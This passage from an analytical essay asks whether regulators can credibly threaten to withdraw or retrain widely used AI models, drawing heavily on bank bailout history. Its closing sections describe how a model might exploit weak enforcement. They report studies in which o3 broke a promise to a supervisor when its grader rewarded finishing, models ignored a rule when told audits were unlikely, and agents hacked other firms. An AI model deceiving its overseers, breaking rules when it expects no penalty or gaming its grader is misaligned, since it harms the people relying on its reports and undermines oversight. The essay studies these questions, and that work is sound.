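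Choosing a substitute from a different family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the reason in a formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that each of two models accepts a false claim, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The probability that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

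An overseer may do better to look for a more accurate substitute than for one from a different maker. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, that rises to 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the shared error rate only to 8.2%, whereas halving each model's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but cut shared mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

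Models can be selected directly for how much they differ from one another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models composed their answers to ordinary prompts. Groups of five chosen for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. Researchers also disagree about how alike models are in open-ended writing. Earlier researchers reported that 25 models' metaphors about time fell into two clusters, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports more than two clusters on each of 12 topics.

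None of these tests measured misconduct, and two models that miss the same mathematics problem won't necessarily both falsify records. But rivals have misbehaved in similar ways in practice. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Union may investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had reported on the incidents in October. The incidents may have had different causes, but if a regulator withdrew both companies' models, many customers would lose both the model they use and the one they would replace it with. The penalty at issue, a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales, would leave both companies' models in service.

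### Three rivals down at once

Substitutes can also fail together because they rely on the same suppliers. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called unusual. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the problems began at about 13:23 UTC for Claude and 13:30 for Grok. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error then kept some users out of ChatGPT from 14:43 to 15:17. Claude's problems lasted until 16:16, and some of Grok's services were down for about three and a half hours. For roughly half an hour, some customers of each company would have found that the other two were also having problems.

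Nobody has shown that the outages had a common cause. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, blamed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents a data centre called Colossus 1 from SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*), but Anthropic described its outage only as an infrastructure issue. Whatever the cause, a company that had named one of these services as the backup for another might have lost both at once. A model running on the company's own machines would have been a safer backup.

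### Penalties short of withdrawal

If replacing a model is too disruptive, an overseer can impose a milder sanction. How disruptive that is depends on which work it interrupts.

A rate limit reduces customers' use by more than it reduces the value they get, because they can give up their least useful requests first. Cutting use by 20% might remove only 5% of the value. But if every request carries the same risk, the limit prevents only 20% of the harm. A rate limit may therefore penalise a developer that charges by use, yet do little to correct the fault.

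Removing the model from sensitive uses prevents more harm when the fault occurs mostly in those uses. For example, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI retired it in March 2026, and GPT-5.4's use of such words fell. A regulator that barred a model only from sorting emergency calls would similarly need a substitute for a small part of the model's work. The disruption per call could still be high, because hospitals may have no other system ready.

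An overseer can also reduce a model's autonomy by requiring a person to approve its actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all would take 33 hours, or the full-time work of about four people. If only the 50 riskiest actions need approval, one person can check them in under two hours. This takes little staff time as long as the company still employs someone who can judge the actions. Approval would not stop a model from misreporting its work if the person checking could see only the model's own report.

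### Retraining compared with withdrawal

Retraining can remove a fault while customers keep the same supplier and most of their software. It requires computing time and staff from the developer, and it can cause customers more trouble than they expect, because training that repairs one behaviour may change others.

Even a routine upgrade can make a model worse at some tasks. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. On an instruction-following test, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4 on average, but on 8.3% of the questions its success rate was at least 20 points lower, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking but almost the same under marking that ignored small formatting differences. A person might not notice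 such differences, but a program that expects an exact format could fail.

Customers also build software around what a model will and won't do. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* gives the example of a company that relies on a model to refuse harmful requests. If the refusals changed, the company might have to add its own filter. According to the essay, narrow, easily noticed behaviours will probably be fairly easy to retrain, but general attitudes and goals could be much harder to change quickly. Retraining, the milder sanction, may therefore be least reliable for the faults that would worry an overseer most.

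These illustrative figures show when each measure is better. Suppose retraining imposes a loss of 3 on customers and has a 60% chance of removing the fault, while moving to a sound substitute imposes a loss of 8 and is certain to remove it.

| Harm the fault would do | Net benefit of retraining | Net benefit of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | −2 |
| 12 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 30 | 15 | 22 |

Retraining is better for minor faults and withdrawal for serious ones. If the substitute shares the fault, withdrawal loses much of its advantage, so retraining may be better even for a serious fault.

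A developer can limit the damage from retraining by releasing the new version to a few customers first. The rest keep using the faulty version, so a staged release suits faults that cause harm slowly. If the new version fails, the developer may also have to go back to the old one, which is not always safe either. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tested models on judging search results, reports that returning to an older model after a successful upgrade can cause more new errors than the upgrade did.

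### When a mild penalty is too weak

In the sanctions game, a milder penalty has to be more likely in order to deter, but it can still work better than a harsh one if the overseer is more willing to use it. With the earlier payoffs (10 for an unpunished offence and 6 for complying), a restriction that leaves the target with −5 deters if it follows three offences in ten, while a withdrawal that leaves it with −20 does not if it follows only one in ten. If the overseer punishes four offences in ten, taking away the gain from the offence is enough to make offending no better than complying.

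A penalty is too weak if the company can treat it as a business expense. Suppose a company expects to be fined 3% of its yearly sales for one in three offences. The expected cost of an offence is 1% of sales, so the company gains by neglecting any safeguard that costs more than that. The fault also remains after the fine unless the company chooses, or is required, to repair it.

Mild penalties also depend on what the overseer can do if the company ignores them. A regulator could enforce a restriction on one company's model by threatening to move that company's customers to a rival's model. If every leading model had the same fault and their makers all resisted, the regulator would have to threaten to withdraw all of those models, which would be much harder to believe.

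## What happened when banks expected to be rescued?

Governments have struggled for decades to make a similar threat believable to banks. A government can let a failing bank close, so that its owners and lenders lose their money. But if many other businesses depend on the bank, its closure harms them too, so the government may rescue it instead. Owners and lenders can anticipate a rescue, and economists have measured how banks respond. Their measurements are the best available evidence on premise 4, that some people behave worse when they expect an overseer to hold back.

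A bank rescue differs from a withheld sanction because the government spends money as well as forgoing a penalty. The prosecution of large companies is a closer parallel, but there is less research on how it affects their conduct.

### Continental Illinois

In the mid-1970s Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank, set out to become one of the largest lenders to American companies. Its domestic business lending grew by 180% between 1976 and 1981, according to *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, a history by the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits. Analysts praised its managers. In July 1982, Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that had sold Continental $1 billion of speculative oil and gas loans, failed.

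Continental had few ordinary savers and relied on large short-term deposits, many from abroad. In May 1984 the depositors began to move their money out electronically. A $4.5 billion loan from 16 other banks did not stop them. Regulators then arranged $2 billion of new capital, and the FDIC promised to protect every depositor and general creditor, although the law insured only $100,000 per depositor. In July the FDIC agreed to take an 80% stake and replaced the top managers. Shareholders lost nearly everything. Because the owners and managers bore the consequences of the failure and the creditors did not, the FDIC's history uses the term "too big to liquidate" rather than "too big to fail".

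The regulators feared that closing Continental would harm other banks. Almost 2,300 banks had money in Continental, and the FDIC counted 66 whose money there exceeded their entire equity (the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses). Congressional staff objected that this count ignored deposit insurance and whatever the banks would recover from Continental's assets. The FDIC's chairman, William Isaac, replied that small banks would still have lost more than $1 billion and that some would have failed. According to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, later research on other banks' share prices found mixed but generally weak evidence that investors expected the trouble to spread. The regulators may have overestimated the harm a closure would do, but they had only days to decide.

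The rescue also ended an attempt to make depositors watch their banks more carefully. In 1983 and 1984, the FDIC had closed 13 banks under a scheme that gave uninsured depositors only part of their money, and it hoped to extend the scheme to banks of every size. Most of these closures came in March and April 1984, just before the FDIC rescued Continental. As in the reputation models, a record of sanctions that were easy to impose had given people little reason to expect one that was hard to impose, and a single concession was enough to undermine that record.

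According to Federal Reserve History, C. T. Conover, who supervised national banks, conceded at a congressional hearing that regulators could not yet handle the collapse of a very large bank. Many listeners took him to mean any of the eleven largest. Congressman Stewart McKinney answered, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail."

After Penn Square failed in 1982, Conover and Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had already urged Continental's directors to change the bank's management and lending policy. By Isaac's account, the directors replied that "this will be the end of the bank and you will be to blame". The regulators took no formal action. They had the power, but Isaac said nobody knew what would happen if they used it on one of the biggest banks in the world. By then it was probably too late to prevent the losses on the bad loans, though firmer action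 might have improved the bank's chances.

### How an expected rescue changes behaviour

Suppose a bank has 100 to invest for a year, 10 from its owners and 90 from lenders. A safe investment will return 102. A risky one is equally likely to return 120 or 80, so its average return is 100, which is worse than the safe investment. For simplicity, lenders charge no interest on a loan they consider safe, and they can see which investment the bank has chosen.

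| | Safe investment | Risky investment, no rescue expected | Risky investment, rescue expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank owes its lenders | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Owners keep if it goes well | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| Owners keep if it goes badly | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Owners keep on average | 12 | 10 | 15 |

If nobody expects a rescue, lenders expect to get back only 80 when the risky investment goes badly, so they demand 100 when it goes well, to average 90. This leaves the owners with 10 on average, so they choose the safe investment and its certain 12. If lenders expect the government to make up any shortfall, they charge nothing for the risk. The owners then average 15 from the risky investment and choose it. The government has to pay the lenders 10 when the investment goes badly, which is half the time.

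The owners in this example lose everything if the investment fails, as Continental's owners did. The expected rescue still changes their choice because it protects the lenders, who stop charging for the risk. Removing the managers and wiping out the shareholders penalizes them for failure but does not solve this problem.

Size then becomes valuable for its own sake. A bank that can borrow 0.15 percentage points more cheaply because it is large saves $1.5 billion a year on $1 trillion of debt. In *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-To-Fail and to Become Systemically Important?*, Brewer and Jagtiani (2013) studied mergers from the years after Continental's rescue and estimated that banks paid at least $15 billion extra in eight mergers that took them above $100 billion in assets. Some of that premium may reflect the greater efficiency of a larger bank rather than hopes of a rescue.

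A guarantee can also make a bank more careful. It lowers the bank's funding costs, which raises its future profits, and the owners lose those profits if the bank fails. Economists call this the charter value effect. In Thompson's sanctions game, this effect would resemble a rise in E, the payoff from complying. Theory alone cannot show whether charter value or moral hazard has the larger effect.

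### How much cheaper was it to be big?

Before 2008 many officials refused to say whether they would rescue a large bank, a policy known as constructive ambiguity. Investors accepted lower interest on large banks' bonds anyway. In March 2008 US authorities supported JPMorgan Chase's purchase of Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank, but in September they let a larger one, Lehman Brothers, go bankrupt. The International Monetary Fund (2014) estimated that the value of expected government support for the remaining large US investment banks fell to zero in the month after Lehman's collapse. Prices in a panic are unreliable, but the estimate suggests that carrying out the threat to let a bank fail changed expectations.

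Because of the panic, governments also rescued many other banks, which removed most of the doubt about whether they would do so again. Several of the rescues were mergers that made some of the largest banks even larger. JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, and Wells Fargo bought Wachovia.

The IMF estimated the funding advantage in two ways. It compared the market price of insuring a bank's debt with the price its shares implied, assuming that a rescue would protect lenders but not shareholders. It also used credit ratings, because agencies rate banks both with and without expected government support. The results, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), varied widely by region.

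| Region | Funding advantage in 2013 (basis points) | Yearly value to the largest banks, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least about 15 | $15–70 billion |
| Japan | 25–60 | $25–110 billion |
| United Kingdom | 20–60 | $20–110 billion |
| Euro area | 60–90 | $90–300 billion |

Across advanced economies, the market-based estimate of banks' funding advantage averaged about 30 basis points over nine years and reached about 60 in 2009. The advantage later shrank in the United States, partly because banks had become less likely to need help. The fall does not show that investors had stopped expecting rescues, because the IMF estimated that support would still be worth about 60 basis points to a bank already in distress, not far below its value before the crisis.

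The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was more doubtful. Its *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014) used 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013 to compare the borrowing costs of a bank with $1 trillion in assets and an otherwise similar one with $10 billion. In all 42 models, the larger bank had lower borrowing costs in 2008 and 2009, but the estimated difference for 2008 ranged from 17 to 630 basis points. For 2013, the estimates ranged from 196 basis points lower to 63 higher, and the larger bank's costs were higher in 30 of the models.

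Much of the spread in the estimates came from how the GAO measured size. Models that used total assets found the larger bank paying 23 to 59 basis points more in 2013, while models that used only a cutoff of $50 billion in assets found it paying 161 to 196 basis points less. The GAO also calculated what would have happened if banks had remained as risky as they were in the crisis, and the advantage of size often reappeared. An expected rescue is worth little when a bank seems unlikely to need one.

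The American Action Forum's *Examining the GAO Report on Expectations of Government Support* (2014), testimony to Congress, called the attempt to measure the subsidy "an elusive quest". It also argued that US rescues had followed no consistent pattern, since the government had helped large and small firms, some of them outside finance. If so, size alone is a poor guide to who will get help. But lenders will still charge some banks less for risk if they think those banks are more likely than others to be rescued.

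Forssbæck and Nielsen (2016), in *TARP and market discipline*, tested that step using the interest rates on 123 US banking groups' subordinated debt from 2004 to 2013. Holders of this debt take losses before other creditors do. Lenders still charged banks more when they were in greater danger of distress, but interest rates responded less to that danger when a rescue was more probable.

### Did guarantees make banks take more risk?

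The effect of expected rescues on banks' risk-taking is hard to study in a crisis, because banks become riskier and governments rescue them at the same time. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) avoids this problem by studying German savings banks, which lost a formal state guarantee when there was no crisis. They had the guarantee until July 2001, when the European Union ordered its removal as an unfair subsidy.

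The study covered 452 savings banks and about 88,000 of their business customers between 1996 and 2006. After the 2001 decision to end the banks' government guarantee, their customers' average score on a standard measure of financial health rose by 7.7%, because the banks had dropped or refused weaker borrowers. The average loan shrank by 17.5%. The remaining customers paid 0.88 percentage points more in interest, although they were safer. Banks that had lent to riskier customers before 2001 changed the most, and 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee showed no similar change. Interest rates on the savings banks' own bonds also rose when the news came out, which suggests that bond investors had previously been charging too little for risk.

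These banks were small, with average assets of €1.8 billion, which makes the experiment cleaner because nobody could suppose they were still too big to fail after the guarantee ended. But their guarantee was written into law, and an unwritten expectation of rescue might have weaker effects.

Other studies of the same decision reached the opposite conclusion. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) examined the Landesbanken, larger regional banks that also lost their guarantees. These banks lent to riskier borrowers after 2001, especially where the owners expected to lose the most future profit, as the charter value effect predicts. They could also keep issuing guaranteed bonds until 2005. *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* reports that even the savings banks took more risk, because the Landesbanken passed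 on their higher borrowing costs, which reduced the savings banks' profits.

The disagreement over the savings banks is unresolved. For the Landesbanken, the four-year transition may have mattered as much as the loss of the guarantee, since it let them borrow cheaply while the guarantee still applied. If a government announces that it will stop rescuing firms after a certain date, they have a reason to take risks before then.

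The largest American case was the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), under which the Treasury invested $205 billion in banks during the 2008 crisis. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) compared banks whose applications the government approved with similar banks that it turned down.

Approved banks lent to riskier borrowers, though they did not lend noticeably more. Compared with the rejected banks, they became 4.9 percentage points more likely to grant a mortgage that was large relative to the borrower's income. They increased their holdings of risky securities by 6.8% and cut their holdings of safer ones by 11.2%. Their ratio of capital to assets, which regulators watch closely, improved by 13.6%, yet their estimated risk of default rose by 21.4%. The official ratios did not reflect the added risk because the banks had mostly switched to riskier assets within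 the same regulatory category.

Some banks won approval but never took the money, and they increased their risks by about as much as the banks that did. This suggests that the signal of future protection, rather than the cash, led banks to take more risk. The government did not choose banks at random, so it may have approved ones that were about to become riskier anyway, although the result survived several attempts to allow for this. The sample also left out the largest banks, as Esade's *Risky business* points out, so the result is weaker evidence about the banks most likely to count on a rescue.

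In *The Effect of TARP on Bank Risk-Taking*, Black and Hazelwood used Federal Reserve data on 81 banks and almost 188,000 business loans. They found that new loans became riskier at large banks that received aid, relative to large banks that did not, but safer at small banks that received aid. The result for small banks rests on only seven that received aid. Officials were urging banks to lend during a recession, which might have led banks to accept weaker borrowers, but the large aided banks took more risk without lending more. In *The (Un)Desired Effects of Government Bailouts*, Behr and Wang (2019) similarly found that the aided banks most affected by the programme took more credit risk without earning higher profits.

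Aid could have made the financial system safer even if it encouraged risky lending. Roman, Berger and Sedunov (2016), in *Do Bank Bailouts Reduce or Increase Systemic Risk?*, found that TARP reduced banks' contributions to the risk of a general financial crisis, mainly by giving them more capital to absorb losses. A rescue can be the right decision at the time even if it encourages risks that later lead to another rescue.

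Together, these studies support a moderate form of premise 4. Lenders respond to the prospect of a rescue, and some banks then take more risk. The size of the effect depends on the bank, the state of the economy and what else the bank stands to lose.

### Why it pays to fail together

A small bank can also expect a rescue if enough others are in trouble at once. *Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models this. If one bank fails, a healthy rival can buy it, so the failed bank's owners lose it and the public loses little. But if many fail together, there are not enough healthy buyers, and the government does better to rescue some or all of them.

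Suppose two banks each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and are rescued only if both fail. If they invest in unrelated businesses, a failing bank has a 10% chance of rescue, because that is the chance that the other bank fails too. If they make the same investments, they always fail together, so a failing bank is always rescued. Copying the other bank therefore raises a bank's chance of rescue without changing its chance of failure.

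A bank that copies its rival loses the chance to outlast it and buy it cheaply. Acharya and Yorulmazer found that small banks have a stronger incentive to copy, whereas size alone may protect a large bank. Rescue is the best policy once the banks have failed, but expecting it encourages the behaviour that makes it necessary, as in Kydland and Prescott's account of building on a flood plain.

Farhi and Tirole (2012) added in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* that some kinds of help are hard to aim at particular banks. When a central bank cuts interest rates to save banks that rely on short-term borrowing, every such bank benefits. The central bank will do this only if many banks are in danger. A bank that expects its rivals to borrow short-term therefore has more reason to do the same, while a cautious bank bears part of the cost of saving the others.

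Neither model shows that banks deliberately plan to fail together. But Duchin and Sosyura found that approved banks added mostly assets exposed to the whole economy, which would make sense for a bank that expected to be rescued in a general crisis but not after a mistake of its own. The banks might have bought those assets simply for their high returns, though. AI developers whose models share a fault would be in the same position as banks with the same bad loans, even if they share it by accident.

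### Too big to prosecute

In March 2002 the US Justice Department charged Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with obstructing justice. Its staff had destroyed documents about Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose accounts the firm had approved. Clients left within weeks. A jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. Most of its 28,000 US employees had to find other jobs. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but it was too late to revive the firm.

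Andersen's clients found other auditors, but only four large firms remained. In 2005 prosecutors found that one of them, KPMG, had sold illegal tax shelters. KPMG admitted wrongdoing and paid $456 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company keeps its promises. Andersen's collapse had made losing another firm more harmful, because large companies would have had only three auditors to choose from.

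In December 2012 HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, admitted to failures that had let Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. It agreed to pay $1.9 billion and accept an independent monitor for five years, and prosecutors deferred the criminal charges. In a 2016 report, Republican staff of a House committee concluded that senior Justice Department officials, fearing for the financial system, had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank. Britain's finance minister had also warned US officials in writing about the possible consequences.

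In March 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told a Senate committee that some financial institutions had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them", because charging them might damage the national or even the world economy. Here an overseer stated premise 3 himself. Two months later Holder said people had misunderstood the remark and that no bank was too big to prosecute.

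In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), the law professor Brandon Garrett counted 306 agreements with companies between 2001 and 2014 in which federal prosecutors deferred or declined to bring charges. They prosecuted officers or employees in only 104 of these cases, or 34%. Fear of economic damage does not explain why prosecutors charged so few people, because an individual can go to prison without putting a company's customers at risk. Evidence against a particular manager may be harder to find than evidence against a company.

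There is a good case for settlements, because they can impose large penalties, require reforms and spare employees who did nothing wrong. HSBC's payment was about five weeks of its 2012 pre-tax profit. That is small for a bank of its size, but it may have exceeded what HSBC had saved by neglecting its controls.

The fear of another Andersen may also be exaggerated. Markoff (2013), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, found no public company that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Prosecutors had presumably spared some of the companies most likely to collapse, so the record does not prove that convictions are harmless. But two very large banks pleaded guilty to crimes in 2014, with Credit Suisse paying $2.6 billion and BNP Paribas $8.9 billion, and both stayed in business after regulators let them keep the licences they needed.

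A settlement still relies on the threat to prosecute if the company breaks it. In 2015 the Justice Department decided that the Swiss bank UBS had violated a settlement over the manipulation of interest rates. It cancelled the settlement, and UBS pleaded guilty and paid $203 million. The department had carried out its threat, but with a penalty that a bank of that size could easily survive. Similarly, an overseer can punish an AI company on which many people depend if it can separate the penalty from the service, which is harder when the service itself is at fault.

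### Making failure less disruptive

The first major US reform after Continental was a 1991 law meant to restrict rescues. It required the FDIC to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank, even if uninsured depositors lost money. It allowed an exception for dangers to the whole system, but only if two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's recommended it and the Treasury secretary agreed after consulting the president. Uninsured depositors went unprotected in 19% of failures from 1986 to 1991 and in 62% from 1992 to 1994. No very large bank failed in those years, so the increase was again little evidence of what would happen when one did.

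After 2008, governments did more to limit the damage a bank failure would cause. Large banks had to hold more capital and write resolution plans, often called living wills, for how the authorities could close or restructure them in an orderly way. The largest also had to issue loss-absorbing debt, whose holders know in advance that they will bear losses before depositors do.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 6 of shareholders' money, 12 of loss-absorbing debt, and 82 of deposits and other debts. If it loses 10, the shareholders lose their 6 and the holders of the loss-absorbing debt lose 4. The authorities turn the remaining 8 of that debt into new shares. The bank now has assets of 90 and owes 82, so it can open the next morning with new owners. The aim is to make the people who agreed to bear the risk pay for the failure while customers keep the service. If this works, the government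 no longer has to choose between a rescue and a collapse.

The reforms changed some expectations. By 2014 two of the three main credit-rating agencies had reduced or removed the government support they assumed for some large US banks, according to the GAO. Several large investors found the new procedures credible, but others doubted the procedures would work if several big firms failed at once.

In 2021 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, evaluated the reforms and concluded that their benefits exceeded their costs. Large banks had become more resilient, and authorities were better equipped to deal with a failure. The board also found that obstacles to closing a large bank in an orderly way remained. The most important test of the new rules, the failure of a bank on the board's list of globally important ones, had not yet happened.

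### The rescues of 2023

On 10 March 2023 regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States, after customers had withdrawn $42 billion in a single day. Its customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, and about 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit, by then $250,000. Marketplace's *The history of too big to fail* (2023) compares the bank with Continental, which had also relied on a concentrated group of depositors whose balances exceeded the FDIC's limit.

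Two days later the government used the exception from the 1991 law to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York, which had also failed. Shareholders lost their investments and senior managers lost their jobs. Neither bank was on the list of globally important banks, which faced the strictest rules because the authorities expected their failure to be dangerous. Over a weekend, the authorities decided that these two failures were also too dangerous to handle in the ordinary way. Large depositors at other banks could reasonably conclude that they would be protected too, although officials refused to promise it.

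Credit Suisse was a stricter test a week later, because it was on the list and had a resolution plan and loss-absorbing debt. The Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy it for 3 billion francs instead of carrying out the plan. The central bank offered up to 200 billion francs of emergency loans, and the government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

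Investors still lost money. Shareholders received less than half of what their shares were worth on the last day of trading, and the authorities cancelled about 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds, a step that a Swiss court ruled unlawful in 2025. The resolution plan may have been workable, and the Financial Stability Board defended the international rules for resolving large banks in a review later in 2023. But officials preferred a sale to a procedure that nobody had used on a bank of that size.

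The sale was possible because Switzerland had a second large bank. It left UBS with assets worth roughly twice the country's yearly economic output, and no other Swiss bank is big enough to buy UBS if it fails.

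## Would an AI system, its maker or its users exploit an empty threat?

Some banks took more risk when they could count on a rescue. Whether dependence on an AI model could have a similar effect depends on who would play the roles of the bankers, lenders and taxpayers.

| Part | Bank | Widely used AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the risk | Managers, who choose what to lend and to whom | The developer, which decides how much to test; customers, who decide how far to rely on the model; possibly the model itself |
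| Gains if all goes well | Shareholders and managers | The developer and its investors; customers who save money |
| Pays if it goes badly | The government and taxpayers | Anyone the fault harms, including people who never chose the model |
| Expects leniency | Lenders, who charge less for risk | Customers, who keep no alternative; investors; possibly the model |

An expected rescue changes a bank's behaviour largely because lenders stop charging for risk. An AI developer's customers are the nearest equivalent of those lenders. A hospital that thought a regulator might withdraw its model would want to see the developer's test results, and might demand a lower price or keep a second system ready. That would give the developer a commercial reason to find faults early. A hospital that expects the model to stay whatever happens has less reason to make these demands, so the developer can neglect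 its testing even if it has never thought about regulators.

The losses are also less visible. A bank rescue appears in the government's accounts, and voters can object to it, but no such account records the losses when an overseer leaves a faulty model in service.

### What an AI system would need

To exploit an empty threat deliberately, a model would need three things:

- knowledge of its situation, including who oversees it, what they could do to it and how many people depend on it;
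- aims that retraining or withdrawal would thwart;
- a fairly accurate estimate that the overseers will hold back.

Some of the motives that worry researchers would not lead a model to exploit an empty threat. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a classic "reward-seeker" is a model that wants a high score on the current episode, meaning the task it is doing now. Withdrawing the model next month would not lower today's score, so the threat of withdrawal would not restrain such a model, and its conduct would not change if the threat became empty.

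A model with longer-term aims, by contrast, might seek its overseers' approval only to protect something else, such as its present goals, which retraining could change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, pointed out that such a model has no reason to keep satisfying its overseers once they can no longer affect what it cares about. Deep deployment could have nearly the same effect if everyone knew the overseers would not act, even though they still could.

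It is also unclear how a model would learn that its overseers were reluctant. A banker can learn this by watching regulators back down for years. A released model usually stays the same until its developer replaces it, so it can learn about recent events only from its instructions, a search or some form of stored memory. News that a regulator backed down could also enter the training data of later models, and might then influence them more than the model that the regulator spared.

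A model could also misjudge the chance of withdrawal. If it estimated 5% when the chance was really 40%, it might misbehave even though the threat was real.

### Do models adjust to whoever judges them?

Højmark and co-authors, who work at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, studied models during reinforcement learning. In this training, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A model that tries to score well and one that tries to do what its developers want will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

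To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, a grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership insisted on finishing the task at any cost. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership insisted on, and never showed an AI system acting on either.

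Both copies then received a coding task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. They could keep the promise or finish the task, but not both. The researchers ran the test on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
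|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as after it learned that the grader rewarded finishing. The results were similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

The researchers also used 14 coding tests to examine harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The tests set the grader's preferences against those of users and OpenAI's leadership, and against the requirements of invented European laws. During training, the grader's influence grew relative to all three, while their influence relative to one another changed little.

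Højmark and colleagues tested only short tasks, and OpenAI had not given these versions the safety training that a released model receives. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. But the large difference between 87% and 9% is good evidence that a model can adjust its honesty to what it has learned about its judge.

The study did not vary whether anyone would punish the model. A grader that scores answers is also very different from a regulator that can withdraw a product, and a model that follows its grader this closely might barely respond to regulators.

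### Experiments with audits and penalties

No published experiment appears to have varied only whether a model was told that its own withdrawal was likely or unlikely. Premise 4 is therefore untested for AI systems, though several experiments come close to testing it.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose a printer toner supplier for a company. The models' instructions included an environmental regulation that required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. One version of the instructions mentioned no penalty. Another said that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. The fine equalled the saving, so the company would have been no worse off breaking the rule even if it were certain to be fined.

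| Model | Obeyed, no penalty mentioned | Obeyed, audit unlikely and fine small |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Mistral Small | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% |
| Five other models | 100% | 100% |

Seven models obeyed less often when they had information that enforcement was weak. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day care in which more parents collected their children late after a fine was introduced, because they treated it as a price.

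However, the company would have paid the fine, not the AI. In the other versions, the stated chance of an audit and the fine rose together, up to a "likely" audit and $7,200, so the experiment cannot show whether the models responded to the odds, the amount or the mere mention of money.

Language models can imitate the way punishment deters people. In *Law in Silico* (2025), agents playing citizens committed many more simulated crimes when they were told that people rarely got into trouble. In three scenarios, they committed none when serious consequences were likely. This is evidence of what the models have learned about people, not of how they would act on their own behalf.

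In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested whether models cheat less when they expect someone to check. They set small programming tasks with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass all five only by breaking the rules. In half the attempts, the instructions warned that a human auditor would review every change.

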